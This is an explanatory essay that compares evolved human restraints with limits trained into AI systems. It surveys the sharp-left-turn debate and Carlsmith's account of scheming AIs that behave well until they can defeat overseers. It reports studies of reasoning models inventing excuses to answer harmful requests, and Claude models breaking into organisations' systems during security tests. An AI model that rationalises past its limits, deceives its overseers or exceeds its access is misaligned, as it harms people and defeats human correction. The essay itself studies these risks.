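If Westermarck was right, Taiwanese parents ran into a limit that nobody had designed. Developers choose which limits to train into an AI system, and they install them by gradient descent rather than natural selection. The human cases make AI restraint look more fragile than it is if gradient descent builds sturdier limits, and they may be too reassuring if it builds weaker ones.

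### One limit, built twice

Suppose the limit is "no more than 800 kcal in a meal". Natural selection has to build it into an animal, and developers have to train it into an AI assistant that orders people's food.

Selection starts from random variation. Some animals stop eating when their stomachs hold 700 grams, others at 800 or 900, and the difference is partly genetic. If the available food contains about 1 kcal per gram, the animals that stop at 800 grams leave the most descendants. They can detect stretch and, more slowly, hormones, but they have no sensor for kilocalories. Selection also acts only on meals that animals really eat, so it can't prepare them for a food that none of their ancestors met. When food with 2 kcal per gram turns up, an animal that relies on stretch alone takes in 1,600 kcal. (People have several signals and do better than this, as the NIH ward trial showed.)

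A genetic repair is slow. Say one member of a population of 10,000 carries a variant that copes with rich food and leaves 1% more offspring. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, so carriers make up half the population after $n$ generations, where

$$1.01^{\,n} \approx 10{,}000, \qquad n \approx 926$$

For humans that is about 23,000 years, and chance usually eliminates such a variant while it is still rare.

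The assistant can use anything in its input, such as a label, a recipe or the customer's instructions. Developers can also train it by letting it place thousands of simulated orders above the 800 kcal limit and penalizing each one, without anybody overeating.

Training can still leave a gap. Imagine a very simple assistant that refuses an order when the score

$$z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

exceeds 800. Here $x_1$ is the number on the label, and $x_2$ is the real energy in the pack, which the assistant can work out from the ingredients. Every pack in training holds one serving, so $x_1 = x_2$, and gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount:

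$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x_1 = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x_2 = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}$$

If both weights start at zero, they end up at ½ each, and the assistant makes no mistakes in training. Then a shop starts selling packs of two 500-kcal servings, labelled with the energy per serving. The assistant calculates a score of 750 and orders a meal that is 200 kcal over the limit. This is the same ambiguity as in the red doors example.

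The developers can add double packs to the training data. Real energy then predicts the penalty better than the label does, so gradient descent shifts weight from $w_1$ to $w_2$, perhaps within hours. Because developers can test and repair the limit, it should be sturdier than an evolved one, but only against problems that somebody thinks of or notices. A more capable assistant that also tried to please a hungry customer might get around the limit in a way nobody had tested, such as splitting a 1,500-kcal meal into two orders.

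### How much information gets through

The two processes also differ in how much they can store. Each DNA base is one of four values, so it carries at most 2 bits, and the human genome's 3 billion bases can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The genome probably holds far less, because much of the sequence is partly random. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argued that the brain's wiring is much too complex for the genome to specify directly, and that the genome must hold compressed rules for building it. He calls this the "genomic bottleneck".

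*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which is small today, could hold as much as the genome's theoretical maximum. A trillion-parameter model could hold 600 times as much, although this extrapolates well beyond the models measured, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

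Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that selection on human ancestors could learn only a handful of bits per generation. That may be too low. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more generous bound on the information a population can gain in one generation:

$$\Delta D \le k\,N\,C$$

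$N$ is the population size, $C$ measures how much fitness varies within the population, and $k$ is 2 if selection acts on both parents. With $N$ = 10,000 and $C$ = 0.03, the bound is 600 bits. Hledík and colleagues doubt that our ancestors sustained such a rate, because strong selection is less efficient and selection can reverse direction, undoing earlier gains.

Either figure is tiny next to the information available in pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each token (a word or part of one) offers a model up to 16 bits at first and about 3 bits later. At 3 bits per token, 10 trillion tokens offer about 30 trillion bits.

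But developers install much of a model's restraint after pretraining, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most 1 bit, even though, as Ord notes, one attempt may run to more than 10,000 tokens. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates that the whole reinforcement learning run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, supplied about 5.3 million bits, less than a thousandth of the genome's capacity. The company also found that when it used reinforcement learning to teach maths to a model with 8 billion parameters, training an add-on of about 3 million parameters worked as well as adjusting all 8 billion.

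So the channel that installs a trained limit can also carry little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) remarks that this arithmetic makes the successes of reinforcement learning look mysterious. Part of the answer may be that pretraining has already supplied the concepts, and picking out one of a million takes only 20 bits, since $2^{20}$ is about a million. Fullness evolved without an existing concept of energy for genes to pick out, whereas a language model has the concept of a kilocalorie before anyone trains it to respect a limit on them.

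Access to human concepts should make a trained limit sturdier if training picks out the right concept. A language model can represent both "don't order more than 800 kcal" and "don't let the checker find an order above 800 kcal". If the checker never misses anything in training, the model gets the same rewards for following either rule.

### Sincere dispositions and shallow patterns

Yudkowsky and Soares think the wide channel makes matters worse. Their argument starts with human ancestors, among whom people who looked like good friends did better. Genes could not encode a complete guide to faking friendship, and people had to look honest long before they were clever enough to work out when lying was safe. Making people care about their friends was a simple way to make them look like good friends, and selection working through a small genome strongly favours simple solutions. This produced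 real honesty and affection in at least some people.

In their view, gradient descent also favours simple solutions, but much less than natural selection does. A model can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it can learn to produce the right words in each kind of situation without any single motive behind them. A limit made of such patterns would be weaker than an evolved disposition, because it might not apply in a situation that none of the patterns cover.

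They connect this with a guess about the models of 2024, which could perform only about 500 sequential steps per token. They pictured such a model as a huge collection of fairly shallow, heavily overlapping patterns, but called this a "wild guess" and acknowledged that the models of 2025 already seemed less shallow. Models that reason at length in writing can also carry out far more steps before they answer, so the guess describes current systems poorly, though the argument about friendship doesn't depend on it.

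An experiment with artificial genomes gives some support to the idea that a narrow channel favours sounder solutions. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used a small network to generate the connections of a larger one. They trained the large network on a task for a while, fitted the small network to the trained connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle.

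In one task, a simulated cheetah earned reward for moving forward quickly. Without the bottleneck, the networks typically learned to make it tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. Networks compressed through a genome about a fifth of their size made it run normally. The researchers then made gravity 50% stronger. Both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered much sooner, because the others had to unlearn tumbling and sliding.

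The benefit did not appear in every test. When Shuvaev and colleagues compressed a network that read handwritten digits, it was no better than an untrained network at learning to recognise clothes. The cheetah results come from a handful of training runs. Fivefold compression is also very mild, since they estimate that specifying every connection in the human cortex would take at least 100,000 times more information than the genome can hold. They used gradient descent for both networks, so the experiment tests the bottleneck, not natural selection. That is mildly good news for developers, who could add their own bottleneck if it turned out to help.

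Innate signals are a problem for the argument about sincerity. The same narrow channel that may have produced real friendship also gave people a fullness signal based on stomach stretch and a suffocation alarm based on carbon dioxide. Selection favours whatever is easy to encode and works at the time, whether that is concern for a friend or a crude proxy. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that most animals did not evolve to be like humans in this respect. Lions, for instance, routinely kill the cubs of other males. A narrow channel therefore doesn't reliably produce restraint that is part of what an animal wants, and it is hard to say how much is lost when the channel widens.

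### Breeders and dogs

Training a model is more like selective breeding than natural selection, because developers choose both the situations a model trains on and what earns a reward, while wild animals are shaped by whatever conditions they happen to face. In the favourite example, dogs, people spent ten thousand years or more turning wolves into animals that respond warmly to human faces and have lower levels of stress hormones, and many breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprovoked. No breeder wanted dogs to maximize their genetic fitness, so their not doing so doesn't mean that breeding failed.

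Gradient descent is more precise than breeding because it calculates how each parameter should change, whereas a breeder has to wait for useful variation and can select only whole animals. Unlike a trained model, a dog's genome also contains no concept of what people want from a dog. Both differences suggest that a trained limit could be sturdier than a dog's reluctance to bite.

Dogs also show how a breeder can damage a stopping signal by accident. In 2016 geneticists reported that about a quarter of Labradors carry a mutation in a gene called POMC, and that carriers tend to be heavier and keener on food. The mutation was far more common among assistance dogs, possibly because dogs that are keen on food are easier to train. Breeders presumably wanted trainable dogs and did not intend to make them hungrier. Developers who reward a model for persisting at long tasks could weaken its readiness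 to stop in much the same way.

The comparison has a more serious limit, which is that dogs are poor planners. A dog that leaves the postman alone has not worked out what it could gain by biting him, and its owner controls the doors and the food. Dogs are good evidence that someone who chooses the criterion can install restraint, but they provide little evidence about whether that restraint would last in an animal that could outthink its breeder.

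### Innate signals as a reward function

People learn most of their skills within one lifetime, so a training run may be more like a human life than the history of a species. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes a theory of this kind by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher.

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and hippocampus, contains very little knowledge at birth and gradually builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and provides the rewards and other signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns to do. Rewards for survival or reproduction would come too late to teach a young animal anything, so the steering subsystem rewards intermediate things such as food, warmth and play.

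The steering subsystem has no concept of a colleague, yet a scientist may feel deeply ashamed after making a mistake in front of one she admires. To explain this, Byrnes proposes circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict how the steering subsystem is about to react. Their predictions attach simple innate signals to ideas that no gene could have specified. For example, a baby laughs when it detects a little danger but is basically safe, as in tickling. With experience, the relevant Thought Assessor learns which more abstract situations bring the same reaction, and eventually the person laughs at jokes.

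Nobody has confirmed the details, but the division fits some of the evidence. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect evolution to have put most of its specific instructions.

On this view, fullness, breathlessness and some kinds of fear are parts of a reward function, the rule that scores what happens to a learner. A restraint trained into a language model is instead part of what the learner has learned. The reward function used to train it is a separate program that normally does not run once the model is in use.

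This changes what we can learn from several of the human cases. A diver who hyperventilates is interfering with a sensor that feeds her reward function, and a patient on semaglutide is adjusting the function on purpose. The closest equivalent in AI is a system that exploits or tampers with its reward during training, like the cheetah on its back. These human cases are weaker evidence about whether a model would reason its way past a reluctance it had already learned.

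Exposure therapy is a better fit, since it seems to change a learned prediction of danger while leaving the innate capacity for fear intact. Reluctance to harm may be the closest match, because on Blair's account people learn which acts to recoil from. If so, Milgram's participants are more relevant to AI restraint than the divers.

A model in use has no reward function, which could make a trained limit either sturdier or weaker. The model has no separate signal that it could dull as easily as a driver dulls her drowsiness with coffee. But a person also keeps learning from her signals. If she talks herself out of resting today, she will be tired again tomorrow, whereas a model that gets past its limit in a new situation receives no correction unless its developers notice.

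Marblestone points out that developers do not train language models the way Byrnes thinks the brain trains itself. Byrnes expects a more brain-like design to replace language models on the way to general intelligence. If he is wrong, his theory has little bearing on AI safety, although the distinction between a reward and what a system learns from it would still hold.

### Retraining can repair a limit or undo it

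Natural selection could not prepare people for condoms or freezers, and culture changed the human food supply much faster than genes could adapt. Developers can anticipate some changes and retrain a model when they miss one. This is probably the strongest reason to expect trained limits to do better than evolved ones. However, later training for another purpose can gradually weaken or remove a limit.

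Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, modelled this. Their agent repeatedly chooses between finishing a task and obeying a rule. It first meets a situation $n_H$ times among people who always reward obedience there. Then it meets the same situation $n$ times in automated training that rewards only the finished task. If the agent simply counts which choice earned the reward, and starts out undecided, its chance of breaking the rule is

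$$\frac{1 + n}{2 + n_H + n}$$

| Lessons in obedience | Task-only lessons before it breaks the rule half the time | Task-only lessons before a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

Giving an agent a hundred times as many lessons in obedience delays the reversal a hundredfold, but delays the first violation less than tenfold. An agent that forgets earlier lessons does much worse. If each new lesson moves it a tenth of the way towards whatever has just earned a reward, seven task-only lessons are enough to reverse any amount of earlier teaching.

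Small neural networks gave similar results. Among those that had learned to predict which choice people would reward, networks that kept training on their whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after about 21 task-only lessons per situation. Networks that trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four lessons.

Brennan and colleagues also tested the networks under a stronger temptation to break the rule. The value of the task had gone up to 3 on an arbitrary scale during training, and they raised it to 6 in situations where the rule should always hold. The predicting networks broke the rule 8 or 9% of the time. Networks trained by reinforcement learning had always obeyed it at values up to 3, but at 6 they broke it 69% of the time if they had practised on their whole history and 83% if they had not. Perfect behaviour in training was very weak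 evidence of how a network would behave beyond it. Giving one of the predicting networks an extra input that marked where the rule applied did not help, and that network broke the rule 43% of the time.

These networks received little more than two numbers as input, and the model leaves out agents that deceive their evaluators, so the percentages don't apply to language models. But developers train language models in several stages, and a later stage may reward only finished tasks. Mixing examples of the limit into every later stage seems a sensible precaution.

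A prohibition that no later training can alter would avoid the erosion, but people could not correct it either. In the model, only agents that make the rewarded choice get copied. If people turn out to want the forbidden act 5% of the time, a line of agents with a fixed prohibition dies out after 20 encounters on average. Fullness has some of the same rigidity, since the stomach does not start measuring calories after years of rich food.

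## The dispute over what human history predicts for AI

Soares's forecast of a sharp left turn rests largely on a single historical example. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness in human ancestors for millions of years, and then their descendants became good at many new things in a short time. As Soares points out, people could land on the moon without generations of selection against bad rocket engineers, because the abilities they already had were general enough. Humans with machines soon far surpassed every other animal on measures such as airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity.

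People's wants did not come to match fitness, as the invention of condoms shows, and Soares observes that people aren't even tempted to change them. Clever people are often eager to correct their beliefs, but they don't long to rewire themselves to enjoy dinner only when it helps them reproduce. In a passage quoted in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Yudkowsky explains the difference by noting that false beliefs lead to failed predictions, so experience pushes very different minds towards the same facts, but not towards the same goals.

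Soares expects AI training to repeat the pattern even if early systems behave well. Chimps follow human cues better than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to conclude that a smarter chimp would be more likely than a smarter squirrel to give up its hunger and eat only for the sake of fitness.

All of this concerns goals. To reach a conclusion about limits, Soares also needs his premise that planning will override any reflex that blocks a goal. Human history gives mixed support for that premise. Divers found a way to suppress the urge to breathe, but hardly anyone tries to overcome an aversion to sex with a sibling.

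### A possibility or a probability

People use the human example to support two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that training can produce a mind whose aims differ from what the training rewarded, and one case is enough to prove it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses the example this way, citing contraception and the taste for sweet food to show that nothing guarantees the aims will match what was rewarded.

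The stronger claim is that AI training will probably go the same way, and a single case says very little about that. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, shows why. If something has happened in $s$ of $n$ trials, the rule puts the probability that it happens next time at

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

If humans are the only relevant trial, the formula gives 2/3. But if every animal species with a brain counts as a trial, and only humans have stopped behaving as selection favoured, then with a million species it gives about 2 in a million. Neither number is a serious forecast, because the result depends on which trials resemble AI training, and that can't be worked out from the formula.

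Steve Byrnes makes the same distinction in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He accepts evolution as an existence proof for claims about learning algorithms in general, but thinks that category is too broad to support predictions about a particular algorithm.

People who don't pursue fitness lack a goal, which is different from having a restraint and getting past it, so they don't show that a planner can get past a limit. The hyperventilating diver is a better example, because she suppresses a working signal. Her case shows that a planner can do this to an evolved limit, but not how often a planner would do it to a trained one.

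### Pope's explanation of the human jump

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that the human jump had a specific cause, which AI training lacks. An animal learns throughout its life, but most of what it learns is lost when it dies, and its genes pass on almost none of it. Humans overcame this limit when they began to pass on knowledge through culture.

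Pope, an AI researcher, illustrates the size of the effect with a rough calculation. Suppose a brain updates itself twice a second. Over a generation of 20 years that makes about 1.2 billion updates, while natural selection makes one. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it accumulates information faster than selection by a factor of about

$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{9}}{10^{4}} \approx 100{,}000$$

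This treats a brain's update and a genetic one as equally informative, which Pope considers conservative.

Developers don't throw learning away on this scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than millions of small ones that they then delete, so they can't get a billionfold gain by starting to keep what their models learn. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker run by "insane space clowns" who fit landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but the only lesson for other carmakers is not to use landmines.

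He accepts that AI abilities could jump, for instance if AI systems took over AI research or began collecting their own training data. He expects trained good behaviour to survive the first kind of jump in particular. As evidence, he pairs eight alignment techniques with eleven recent technical advances and predicts that none of the 88 pairs would clash catastrophically. He urges researchers to test such pairs, which makes this one of the easier claims in the dispute to check.

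If Pope is right, developers should have more warning, because abilities would grow more gradually and limits would presumably fail in small ways before they failed in large ones. But his explanation covers only how fast people gained abilities, not what they did to their limits afterwards. People also learned through culture how to get past several of those limits. Freedivers, for example, teach one another to bear the contractions. A language model's training text already contains a lot of such knowledge, so a model may not need a cultural revolution of its own to find a way round a restraint.

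### Is the human jump evidence at all?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Pope asks for too close a match. His *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) argues that AI systems improving AI would closely resemble humans working out how to train other humans. Pope's comparison also requires an inner learner to have billions of times more optimization than the process that built it. Mowshowitz asks why this is necessary, since the learner might only need to be better at the things that matter.

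He also thinks that selection restrained human culture to some extent. Celibate religious communities, for example, stayed small because their members had no children. This restraint worked better when culture changed slowly. Similarly, people might correct an AI's limits but do so too late.

Mowshowitz then imagines a different history, in which civilisation took millions of years to develop and people consciously pursued genetic fitness. That history would have reassured anyone worried about AI, so our actual history should be at least slightly worrying.

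In a reply that appears below Mowshowitz's essay, Pope puts the disagreement in terms of probability. Let $G$ be the claim that general features of optimization cause sharp left turns, and let $E$ be the human one. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(\neg G \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\neg G)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid \neg G)}$$

Pope reads Soares as saying that the human jump would have been very unlikely without such general features, which would make $P(E \mid \neg G)$ close to 0 and the evidence very strong. Pope puts that probability close to 1, because he thinks culture would have caused the jump anyway. The last fraction is then about 1, so the evidence makes almost no difference.

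Most people should probably be somewhere in between. Someone who initially gives $G$ a 20% probability, and thinks there was an even chance that culture alone would have produced the jump, ends up at 33%. So Mowshowitz is right that the human case is evidence for anyone who isn't certain of Pope's explanation, though it may be weak evidence.

AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit and a co-author give a reason to doubt that explanation. Animals pass on more than genes, since their young also imitate them, acquire their microbes and inherit structures such as dams. In two areas of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons fire both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing, which suggests a large capacity for imitation. If passing on learning is so valuable, and other species already had ways to do it, it is odd that they did not benefit from it much more.

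Kulveit and his co-author suspect that culture took off more like an epidemic, which grows once each case infects more than one other person. A small change could then have had a sudden and huge effect. They don't claim to know that this happened, but they argue that nobody understands the human jump well enough to say that AI development lacks its cause. They also distrust strong conclusions from evolution that AI development does share that cause.

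Pope answers that other animals' channels for passing on what they learn are saturated. Each generation gets the same fixed head start from its parents, whereas human culture keeps adding to what it passes on. This seems to describe the difference correctly, but it doesn't explain what removed the ceiling for humans. A small cause could still produce a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities, possibly just after its limits passed their last test.

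### Old drives in a new training run

Another of Pope's objections matters more for limits. People who use the evolution analogy usually treat the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, but no one alive today learned anything in the ancestral environment. Each brain starts afresh and learns from its own surroundings, so a man who loves ice cream learned to love it by eating it. Pope argues that the right comparison is between two models that developers trained with the same method on different data, and that it would be no surprise if they behaved differently.

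This objection weakens the human cases that involve innate drives, as does Byrnes's comparison of those drives to a reward function. Overeating shows how an old drive works in new surroundings, not how a learned restraint fails in an unfamiliar situation. The objection does not apply to Milgram's participants, because they had learned not to hurt people long before his experiment.

Mowshowitz is not reassured by the fact that each model is trained afresh. If a system's aims depend so heavily on the details of its training, he argues, developers who keep changing the data and methods have little assurance about the next model. Pope replied that he found this baffling, since a system's aims could hardly come from anything other than its training. On either view, developers have to install and test each limit again in every new model.

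### Sotala on what selection selects

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, rejects the premise that evolution optimized people for fitness. He sees fitness as a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not as a target.

He asks the reader to imagine breeding moths for a light colour. The breeder starts with 100 moths, which carry 120 copies of a light gene variant and 80 of a dark one. She lets all the light moths breed, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each contributes 100 gene copies to the next generation, the fitness of the two variants is

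$$\text{light: } \frac{5{,}400}{120} = 45 \qquad \text{dark: } \frac{2{,}600}{80} = 32.5$$

The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly she selected for it. The traits favoured by natural selection also keep changing. Dark moths survived better than light ones when soot blackened English cities, and the reverse was true once the air cleared.

Sotala argues that people have changed much less than Soares suggests when judged by the traits that selection favoured. They still want sex, most still want children, and they still look after the children they have. Limiting family size is not new either, since people have always weighed children against other things. During one period of fieldwork among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. If developers train an AI towards one constant aim, it might stay even closer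 to that aim than people have stayed to theirs.

One critic replied that the colours of wild moths were not arbitrary. Birds ate the moths they could see, so survival and reproduction explain why selection favoured dark moths in one period and light moths in another. The critic also pointed out that a drive can persist unchanged while its consequences change completely. Sotala agreed with this last point and accepts that a trained behaviour may continue after it stops serving its original purpose. He rejects the stronger prediction that an AI's behaviour will depart from its training beyond recognition.

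His concession is enough to show that a limit can become less useful without changing. Fullness works as it always has, but people still overeat when their food is soft and dense. Similarly, a model might refuse everything that resembles the harmful requests in its training and still carry out a harmful plan that looks different.

### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, goes further than Sotala. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he argues that humans are a spectacular success by any reasonable measure of reproduction. There are about 8 billion people and perhaps 200,000 chimpanzees, or about 40,000 people for each chimpanzee. If intelligence regularly led species to abandon reproduction, he would expect to find traces of earlier civilisations that died out, such as ruined cities built by intelligent dinosaurs.

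The missing ruins are weak evidence. Only one species is known to have built cities, so the absence of other ruins may show how rarely city-building species arise, not how well they do afterwards.

Critics of the essay objected to its measure of success. Selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to the total. A gene variant that gives its carriers slightly more offspring, but with each copy slightly lowers the fertility of everyone in the species, will spread to the whole population even as the population shrinks. A variant with the opposite effects would make the species more numerous, but selection would eliminate it. Cannell replied that this distinction is a detail, because humans are not a failure on either measure.

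A more damaging reply is that if we define a search's target by its outcome, every search will appear to have succeeded. People built farms and hospitals because they wanted food and health, and the population growth that followed does not show that their drives track fitness. Byrnes remarks that if people cared about fitness itself, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors. Now that more people can choose how many children to have, birth rates in most countries are below the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to keep a population stable.

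Cannell's standard is also the wrong one for judging limits on AI. He writes that evolution protected human reproduction with many layers, and that each layer can fail in many individuals, or even most, without mattering to the species. By that standard the urge to breathe works very well, because too few freedivers drown to affect the size of the human population. Developers need a stricter standard, because a single copy of a model that gets past its limits could do harm that the good behaviour of a million other copies would not undo.

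### Byrnes's designer

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to yield detailed lessons, but he thinks a modified story still supports part of the worry. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a demigod called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She writes the brain's learning algorithm and chooses its innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tries the design out in Africa, adjusts it until people behave in ways that spread their genes, then leaves and comes back in 2025 to look.

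Ev stands for AI developers, and a human lifetime stands for a training run. Ev designs the learner directly instead of searching blindly over genomes, which removes the mismatch that Pope objects to. People have all the drives she gave them, but she is still surprised that they care deeply about tattoos and horoscopes. They have also invented ice cream and video games, which satisfy those drives more directly than anything in the test environment did. Some people dislike parts of her design and alter them, taking Ozempic (a brand of semaglutide) for hunger or Adderall for attention.

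Byrnes blames changes people made to their own world. People generate ideas, keep the ones that make sense, and build on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. Byrnes objects that Pope explains how people transmit ideas but leaves out how they judge and accumulate them. An AI that could do all of this by itself would keep creating situations its training had not covered. In January 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available models did not yet do this to any significant degree, but he expected later systems to.

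Ozempic fits Byrnes's argument less neatly than he suggests. Ev, who personifies evolution, would not have foreseen the drug, yet patients take it to strengthen the feeling of fullness she gave them. A mind that can change its own limits may tighten them if it wants what they protect.

Ev also spent 100,000 years away, whereas developers can watch their systems while they are in use. Byrnes regards this supervision as a more important difference than testing beforehand. He remains mostly pessimistic, partly because he doubts that humans will stay involved in every step once AI systems can learn and invent on their own.

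He also fairly considers the optimists' best argument, which is that people can object to an outcome long before anyone knows how to bring it about. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, for example, but he firmly opposes anyone making one. A prohibition can therefore cover more than its holder is able to do. This is encouraging for limits that concern outcomes, but not for limits that respond only to how an act looks, like the flinch from a rubber knife. It also doesn't show that training will produce limits that concern outcomes.

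### The argument over the book

The dispute revived after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book's theory makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, so nobody can test it on present ones. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendly behavior is little evidence of friendly motives, because its makers trained it until it acted that way. Barnett and his co-authors, who run the AI company Mechanize, answer that one could say the same about anyone. In their example, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but it would be silly to think so without specific evidence.

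Soares had partly conceded the point in 2022. He wrote that, inconveniently, people who doubted his view were likely to go on doubting it until it was too late, because most of the early evidence he expected had already come in. Being hard to test in time is a serious weakness in a forecast, though it is different from being impossible to test. The charge of untestability has less force against narrower claims about limits. For example, researchers can already check whether a model that refuses a request in one form will carry it out in another.

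Barnett and colleagues also argue that gradient descent resembles human learning more than it resembles evolution, and that people generally turn out as their upbringing trains them. Someone raised where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

The example is a good one, because a moral rule learned in childhood is close to a trained limit. But medieval European merchants lived under such a ban on charging interest, and some of them hid the interest in the exchange rates on bills payable in another currency. Their upbringing may well have taught them that charging interest was wrong, but it did not stop them from planning around the ban.

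Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, defended the book against another critic, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger had objected that it relied on the analogy with evolution without addressing the differences. Harms replied that the book makes simple arguments and then uses the analogy to give uninformed readers an intuition for them. He granted that the main text does not explore the differences exhaustively. On his account, the analogy is mainly a teaching aid, a much weaker role than serving as evidence of how likely the outcome is.

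The blogger did estimate how likely it is, by multiplying the probabilities of five steps. Someone builds superintelligent AI (0.9), ordinary training fails to align it (0.3), better methods fail too (0.3), nobody shuts it down after a near miss (0.4), and it is able to defeat humanity (0.8):

$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 \approx 0.026$$

Harms distrusts this method because people tend to choose moderate numbers for every step and overlook other routes to the same disaster. The result also depends heavily on the two figures of 0.3, which are guesses about whether training will work. If both were 0.8, the total would rise to 18%, and human history gives no good way to choose between the two values.

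Harms adds that even if training an AI on human approval worked perfectly, it could instil only the limits that the people giving approval recognise. For example, an AI that slaveholders trained this way would learn to argue for slavery.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith addresses a different part of the book's case, the claim that AI motives will be alien and therefore dangerous. He argues that motives need not be human-like to be safe, provided that the AI follows instructions safely on the inputs that matter. This favours limits over goals, because developers who want an AI to share human values have to get many things right, whereas a limit only has to rule out certain acts in the situations that arise.

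Carlsmith's earlier report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), describes how this could go wrong. He suggests improving the evolution analogy by imagining selection that acts directly on whole human brains, which already understand what fitness is. Such selection might produce people who value fitness for itself, or people who pursue it only to gain power for other aims later. The two groups could behave the same way while selection lasted.

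Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like the second outcome. They argue that limits have to hold the first time an AI could defeat its overseers, because nobody could repair them afterwards. Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They say AI systems will pass through a similar stage, in which people can see failures and correct them. That is a reasonable expectation for limits that fail through clumsiness or unfamiliar inputs, but it is much less reassuring about a system that understands its position and keeps to its limits only until it no longer has to.

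## Language models and their trained limits

Developers have trained language models to refuse dangerous requests, follow the rules of a task and leave other people's computers alone. Many of these models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Researchers can therefore check whether a trained limit holds when a model can reason about it.

A model might fail to stop in the same ways as a tired driver. The driver may keep driving despite feeling drowsy, mask the feeling with coffee, or never feel drowsy at all, as can happen after two weeks of too little sleep. The chain of thought helps to tell these failures apart in a model, but it can leave out the real causes of the model's behavior.

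### Excuses for answering

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that developers had trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. Before this harmless training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 requests in a standard safety test, and afterwards they gave harmful answers to 60 to 95%.

Depending on the model, the chain of thought contained an excuse in 20 to 60% of the harmful answers. The model might assume that the user worked in security, or that the question was hypothetical, when the user had said neither. These models could still recognise harm. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, they also wrote that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models only to classify the requests, the models labelled 95 to 99% of them unsafe.

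Measurements inside one model with 7 billion parameters suggest that the excuse silences the warning signal, as the driver's coffee did, though the model appears to overrule it. Yong and Bach found a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracks its estimate of how harmful a request is. When the model wrote an excuse, this measure fell by 2.9 on average, though the request was no less harmful. When they made it write a different sentence at the same point, the measure hardly moved. Refusals returned when they artificially raised the measure after an excuse.

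There is no evidence that the model wrote excuses to weaken its own limit. Excuses also don't explain the whole failure, since many harmful answers came without one, and the 7-billion-parameter model was already more inclined to comply before it started reasoning. Later training probably also eroded the limit, an effect that Brennan and colleagues modelled.

Yong and Bach restored the model's refusals by retraining it with as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety, added to its 1,000 science and maths examples. The model then refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse for complying, so a model can produce arguments against its limit and still keep to it.

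### Break-ins during security tests

Models with much more safety training have also reasoned their way past limits. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a much less favourable assessment of the models' behaviour.

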